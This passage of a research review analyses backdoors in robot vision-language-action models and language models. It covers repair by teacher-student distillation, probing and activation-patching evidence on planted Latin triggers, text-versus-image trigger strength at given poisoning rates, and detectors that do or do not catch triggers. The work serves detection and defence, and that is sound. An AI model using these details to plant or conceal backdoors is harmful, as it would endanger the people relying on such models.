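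The researchers set up two copies of the same simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher receives only the trigger-free image and chooses an action, which the simulator then carries out in both scenes. This keeps the two robots in the same position, so each step yields a pair of images that differ only in the trigger. Write o for the clean observation, o\* for the triggered one, T for the teacher and S for the student. The loss is the average of

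‖S(o) − T(o)‖² + ‖S(o\*) − T(o)‖²

The first term preserves the student's normal behaviour, and the second removes its response to the trigger. Suppose the model has a DropVLA backdoor and the teacher keeps the gripper closed (+1) in the clean scene. The student starts as an identical copy of the teacher, so it opens the gripper (−1) in the triggered scene, and the second term is (−1 − 1)² = 4. Training reduces this term towards zero by making the student keep the gripper closed in both scenes.

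The table gives the share of LIBERO-10 tasks that the robot completed before and after the repair.

| Attack | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

The repaired models did about equally well with and without the trigger, and the largest loss in normal performance was 2.2 points. *TMT* calls these results preliminary.

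Obtaining the paired observations is the hard part. A detector's alarm doesn't identify the trigger, so someone has to work it out from the saved images, perhaps helped by a region that TrustVLA has marked. If the trigger has two parts, such as DropVLA's red dot and the word "carefully", they have to find both. Once the trigger is known, a simulator can produce the pairs easily. With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene exactly and repeat the same movements with and without the trigger object, which mustn't get in the way of the arm.

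*TMT* does not report testing whether the repair also works for a different mug or word, or for a second backdoor in the same model. The loss does not train the student to unlearn a trigger that never appears in the pairs, and if a trigger were in both scenes, the student would learn the teacher's response to it. An owner who has found one backdoor in a model has good reason to suspect its supplier of planting others, and may do better to replace the model.

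## What the attacks show about learned representations

The detectors and repairs above depend on assumptions about how a model represents a trigger and turns it into an action. Most of the evidence from embodied agents consists of success rates, which measure a model's behavior but not the mechanism behind it. The best evidence about mechanism comes from experiments on language models in which researchers changed internal values and measured the effect on the output.

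### Features that exist before any poisoning

An attacker who picks a mug as the trigger may not need to teach the model what a mug looks like. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unpoisoned OpenVLA-OFT with frozen weights already represents such objects. At each layer they used a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of feature entries (channels) to decide whether an object is present. They counted the fewest channels the probe needed to correctly classify a given share of both the scenes with the object and the scenes without it. A few channels were enough in several layers of the projector and in early layers of the language model, while deeper layers generally needed more. The pattern was the same for all three objects tested.

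The cosine similarity of 0.98 that *BadVLA* reports between clean and triggered features before the attack does not rule out a clear difference in a few entries. Suppose a feature has 4,096 entries, each +1 or −1, and the trigger flips the sign of 41 of them. The similarity is then (4,096 − 82)/4,096, or 0.98, but any one of those 41 entries reveals the trigger perfectly.

A probe shows only that the information is present in the model's representations. During poisoning, the model could ignore that information and learn a separate trigger detector. *BadVLA* concludes from the attack's success with physical objects that the model learned "latent trigger concepts" rather than memorising pixels. But a new detector that tolerates changes in angle and position would produce the same success rates.

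There is causal evidence that backdoor triggers in language models reuse the models' existing language circuits. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German. Using activation patching, the researchers ran the model on a text with a fake Latin phrase, replaced the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between words) with its average output for the real phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They also identified the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French or German.

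The ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten for ordinary language had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and language. Their Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) was 0.18 to 0.43, while two random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

But the overlap may arise simply because any backdoor that produces French has to use the parts of the model that write French, however it recognises the trigger. The result is therefore better evidence that the backdoor reuses the parts of the model that produce output than that it reuses existing detectors. Removing the shared heads made the model clearly worse at predicting the German continuations, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

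A test on a robot model could separate the two kinds of reuse. Researchers would find the channels that indicate a mug is present in a clean VLA, then poison a copy of the model with ordinary demonstrations. With a mug in view, they would fix those channels in the poisoned copy at the values they take when there is no mug. If the backdoor depends on the existing channels, this should stop it from working, while fixing the same number of random channels should make little difference. If the backdoor has its own detector, it would keep working in both cases.

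### Does "Stop" have to mean stop?

When He and colleagues moved the features of triggered images towards the feature of the word "Stop", the attack's success rate on their navigation agent rose from 75% to 100%. The agent may already have connected this feature with stopping, or the feature may simply have been distinct enough for the policy to learn the connection when it was then trained on triggered views labelled "stop". In the second case, any equally distinct feature could have produced the same result, whatever its meaning.

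With the Anchor Loss alone, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that the attack works by borrowing the meaning of "Stop", because the policy had learned to keep moving even when its features were close to that word. The word's meaning may still make stopping easier for the policy to learn, but it doesn't determine the action.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a trigger can produce a meaningful output through internal states that do not resemble it. The researchers trained probes to tell French from English at each of the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. After the Latin trigger phrase, they classified the model's internal state as English through most of the middle and late layers,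 and as French only at the very end.

The researchers replaced the state at the trigger phrase's last token with the state from a run that had common English words in place of the phrase. This removed about 95% of the shift towards French, whether they did it at an early layer, a middle layer or the last layer. The last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, accounted for about 63% of the trigger's effect on the output.

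Kulumba and colleagues found that the differences between French and English sentences had no consistent direction in layers 16 to 29. This casts doubt on their description of the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French, so they rely on the replacement experiments as their main evidence. The probes do establish that a signal can cause French output while a detector trained on ordinary French misses it.

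The navigation experiment lacks a control that uses "banana" or a random vector as the anchor instead of "Stop". If all the anchors were equally far from the clean features, this control would help show whether the attack depends on the meaning of "Stop" or only on the anchor being distinct. If the other anchors worked as well as "Stop", distinctness would be enough. A stricter version would leave triggered views out of the policy's training, so that only the anchor connects the ball with stopping. If the agent then stopped at the ball with the "Stop" anchor but not with the others, the attack would depend on the word's meaning.

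### Images against instructions

The yoga-ball agent doesn't obey instructions to keep moving, seemingly because a visual shortcut overrides language, but it may never have connected the warning with the ball. The attention weights in Navigation as Wish suggest a third possibility, that poisoned training itself breaks the link between words and views.

To show that a trigger overrides an instruction, an experimenter first needs an instruction that a clean agent obeys. For example, a clean agent might stop at a ball when told to stop there and continue when told to continue, at least nine times out of ten for each instruction. If a backdoored agent stopped under both instructions, the trigger would have overridden the instruction to continue.

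#### Text wins in vision-language models

Experiments on models that answer in text seem to show a textual shortcut rather than a visual one. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) poisoned about 1% of the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models with seven billion parameters. In one attack, the poisoned examples contained both a rare word in the instruction and a small patch of noise at a random place in the image. The study then tested the word and the patch separately.

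The researchers also repeated the training with counterexamples that contained only the word or only the patch and had normal answers. The table covers two of the five target behaviours: refusing to answer and describing every image as the *Mona Lisa*.

| Model and target | Training | Word only | Patch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, refusal | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-1.5, refusal | With counterexamples | 79.1% | 0% | 81.7% |
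| Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | Ordinary | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, refusal | With counterexamples | 9.8% | 0% | 93.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, *Mona Lisa* | Ordinary | 98.7% | 0% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, *Mona Lisa* | With counterexamples | 45.9% | 0.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, *Mona Lisa* | Ordinary | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, *Mona Lisa* | With counterexamples | 8.8% | 0.1% | 84.7% |

After ordinary training, the patch contributed almost nothing. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the models' greater sensitivity to text, and notes that text remained the stronger trigger even with counterexamples. But the Qwen2.5-VL results show that this model could learn to use the patch. Once the word alone no longer predicted the target, the model refused in 93.6% of cases with both triggers and in 9.8% with the word alone. In ordinary training, the word was sufficient, so the model gained little by also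 learning the patch.

On its own, the patch never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse when 1% of the data was poisoned, but it did so 99.3% of the time at 5%. A faint picture laid over the full image made the same model refuse 97.3% of the time at 1%, although a striped pattern laid over it never did. The patch was also more effective when the researchers trained the entire model. At 5%, it then produced the *Mona Lisa* description in 98.4% of cases, compared with 59.5% when the image encoder was frozen.

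#### Mixed results in robot models

Evidence from VLAs is mixed on whether visual or text triggers work better. An and colleagues chose visual triggers for FlowHijack because they call these models "vision-dominant", based on preliminary studies. In DropVLA, a red dot also worked better than a trigger word when poisoned data was scarce. In *AttackVLA*, however, Li and colleagues found that a trigger word worked better than a popcorn container used as a visual trigger, and better than the two combined. They attribute the weaker combined result to interaction between the two modalities during learning.

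Differences in how consistent the triggers are probably explain much of the disagreement. A word produces the same tokens every time and DropVLA's dot stays in place, but the container's appearance varies and the patch in the vision-language model attacks changes position. The more consistent trigger usually has the stronger effect, as the earlier 20/80 calculation would suggest, because a model can more easily represent it distinctly.

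That doesn't explain why DropVLA's trigger word, which is just as consistent as the dot, became unreliable at low poisoning rates. Robot training may partly explain it, because a VLA has to respond to small changes in the image throughout a task while the instruction stays the same. This is only a guess, and DropVLA's results varied so much between training runs that any explanation is uncertain.

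The existing studies don't support a general claim that either text or images have more influence. For a fair comparison, researchers could first adjust a trigger word and a trigger object until each needs the same number of poisoned examples to reach 90% success on its own. They could then train a model on both triggers together and test each separately. Running this test on both a vision-language model and a vision-language-action model built on it would show whether robot training increases the influence of images relative to text.

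### Two agents with the same clean record

A navigation agent can pass every trigger-free test and still have learned a rule that a yoga ball triggers. Suppose an agent's choice depends only on whether it has reached the end of its directions and whether a ball is in view.

| End of directions | Ball in view | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Continues | Continues |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
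| No | Yes | Continues | Stops |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Stops |

If the test houses contain no balls, testers see only the first two rows, where the agents behave identically. More tests in the same houses repeat those rows. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 possible scenes, and a tester who tried every scene without a ball would still miss half of them.

This follows from logic alone, but it is less clear how much the behaviour of real networks varies where clean data doesn't constrain it. Training doesn't produce a random policy from among those that fit the demonstrations, and it may favour simple ones that also work in new scenes. For instance, an ordinary OpenVLA still completed at least 95% of its tasks on average with a red mug or a red stick in view. One could therefore argue that good behaviour on clean inputs is a reliable guide in practice.

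Performance on trigger-free tasks is a much better guide to how a model will behave on other inputs when the model was honestly trained than when its origin is unknown. OpenVLA with the INFUSE backdoor did almost as well on trigger-free tasks as the model without a backdoor, yet it failed nearly every task with the trigger present. An attacker selects a policy that honest training would be very unlikely to find.

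To measure how much models trained without a backdoor can differ despite doing equally well on clean tests, researchers could train a few dozen from different random initializations, keep those with equal success rates, and compare their actions around unfamiliar objects. If the models nearly always agreed, a suspect model that behaved very differently would deserve closer inspection. If they often disagreed, clean tests would be a poor guide to how a model acts around unfamiliar objects, even when its developer is trustworthy.

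### A common internal mark

Several detectors depend on triggered inputs producing a recognisable pattern inside the model. TrustVLA checks for a loss of contrast between image patches, TMT for unusual changes from layer to layer, and AMDET for unusually similar word features in text encoders. Wang and colleagues explain why attention to a trigger makes word features more alike.

An attention head gives each word a weighted mix of information from the whole sentence. In clean sentences, the encoders put most of the weight on the marker that opens the sentence, but in triggered ones they put it on the trigger. Suppose every word takes a share w of its new feature from the trigger and the rest from a contribution of its own, and that all these contributions have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between two words is then

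w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

which is 0.5 when w is 0.5 and 0.99 when w is 0.9. Strong attention to any single token therefore makes words more alike.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in BERT, an older family of language encoders. Attention heads in backdoored models varied widely, but the 1% with the most concentrated attention gave trigger words far more weight than other words. Clean models gave trigger words and other words about equal weight.

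Different triggers leave different marks inside the model. *BackdoorVLM* mapped LLaVA-1.5's visual attention on two example images and found that it concentrated sharply on a noise patch but spread out when the trigger was a faint picture over the whole image. A given method can also miss some marks. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) found that Spectral Signatures, a standard test of internal features, separated triggered from clean images no better than chance on two vision-language models.

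#### What a t-SNE plot can show

Researchers often use t-SNE plots to judge whether triggered and clean features overlap, as He and colleagues did. t-SNE is designed to keep each vector close to its nearest neighbours in the plot. It doesn't preserve longer distances, so gap widths and cluster sizes mean little. The plot also changes with the settings and the random starting positions.

If each view were described by two numbers, a kitchen might be at (0, 0), the same kitchen with a ball (the trigger) at (0, 1), a hallway at (10, 0) and the same hallway with a ball at (10, 1). Each view with a ball is closest to the view of the same room without one. In a larger set of such views, t-SNE would tend to group the points by room and mix triggered views with clean ones, even though the second number separates them perfectly. This could be why He and colleagues' plot showed mixed features for an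 agent that stopped at the ball 75% of the time.

A clear gap in a plot of the features is evidence that they differ, but it doesn't show that the policy uses the difference. Researchers can confirm the difference by testing a probe on new scenes, and they can change the features to see whether the difference affects the action.

#### A mark that detects but doesn't control

Fu and colleagues call the image region that TrustVLA finds a "compact causal footprint", because hiding it returns their alarm score to normal. This test shows that the region matters, but not that the internal mark detected by the alarm causes the robot's failure. Hiding the region also hides the trigger, which would remove both the mark and the failure even if the trigger caused them separately.

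This distinction matters in language models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They looked for directions that activate on Gaperon's Latin triggers, then removed those directions when the model processed triggered prompts or added them when it processed clean ones.

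In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, one direction in an attention layer detected the French trigger perfectly. Adding it to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the candidate directions there didn't reduce the trigger's effect. Directions in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, did control French output. Removing a selected set cut French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding a single direction to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding directions from the same autoencoders, which had trained on text with extra trigger examples, never produced German. With autoencoders trained without any triggers, adding a direction at the same layer produced German 93% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that such directions can switch the language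 without revealing how the trigger itself does so.

The perfect detection scores should be read with some caution. Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary training documents, so a direction that responds to any odd Latin phrase would also have scored well. The removal results are stronger evidence because they show an effect on the output.

The study also offers limited evidence that different triggers share a feature in a model's representations. In 13 of the 27 layers of the larger model that qualified for comparison, some of the same directions could be used to detect both the French and the German trigger. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model had no such overlap in ten layers. However, both triggers are three-word Latin phrases that the same developers planted for similar purposes, so they have much more in common than triggers such as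 a yoga ball and a starting pose.

The corresponding experiment on robots would leave the trigger in view and return only the internal signal suspected of marking the backdoor to its normal value. If the robot resumed its task, the signal would be part of how the trigger changes the robot's actions. If the robot still failed, the signal could help detect the attack but not repair the model. Researchers should take the same measurements on clean models shown the same objects, and on a model openly trained to stop at a red cone. If the signal also appeared for the cone, it would indicate a strong learned response to an object, whether or not that response was secretly planted.
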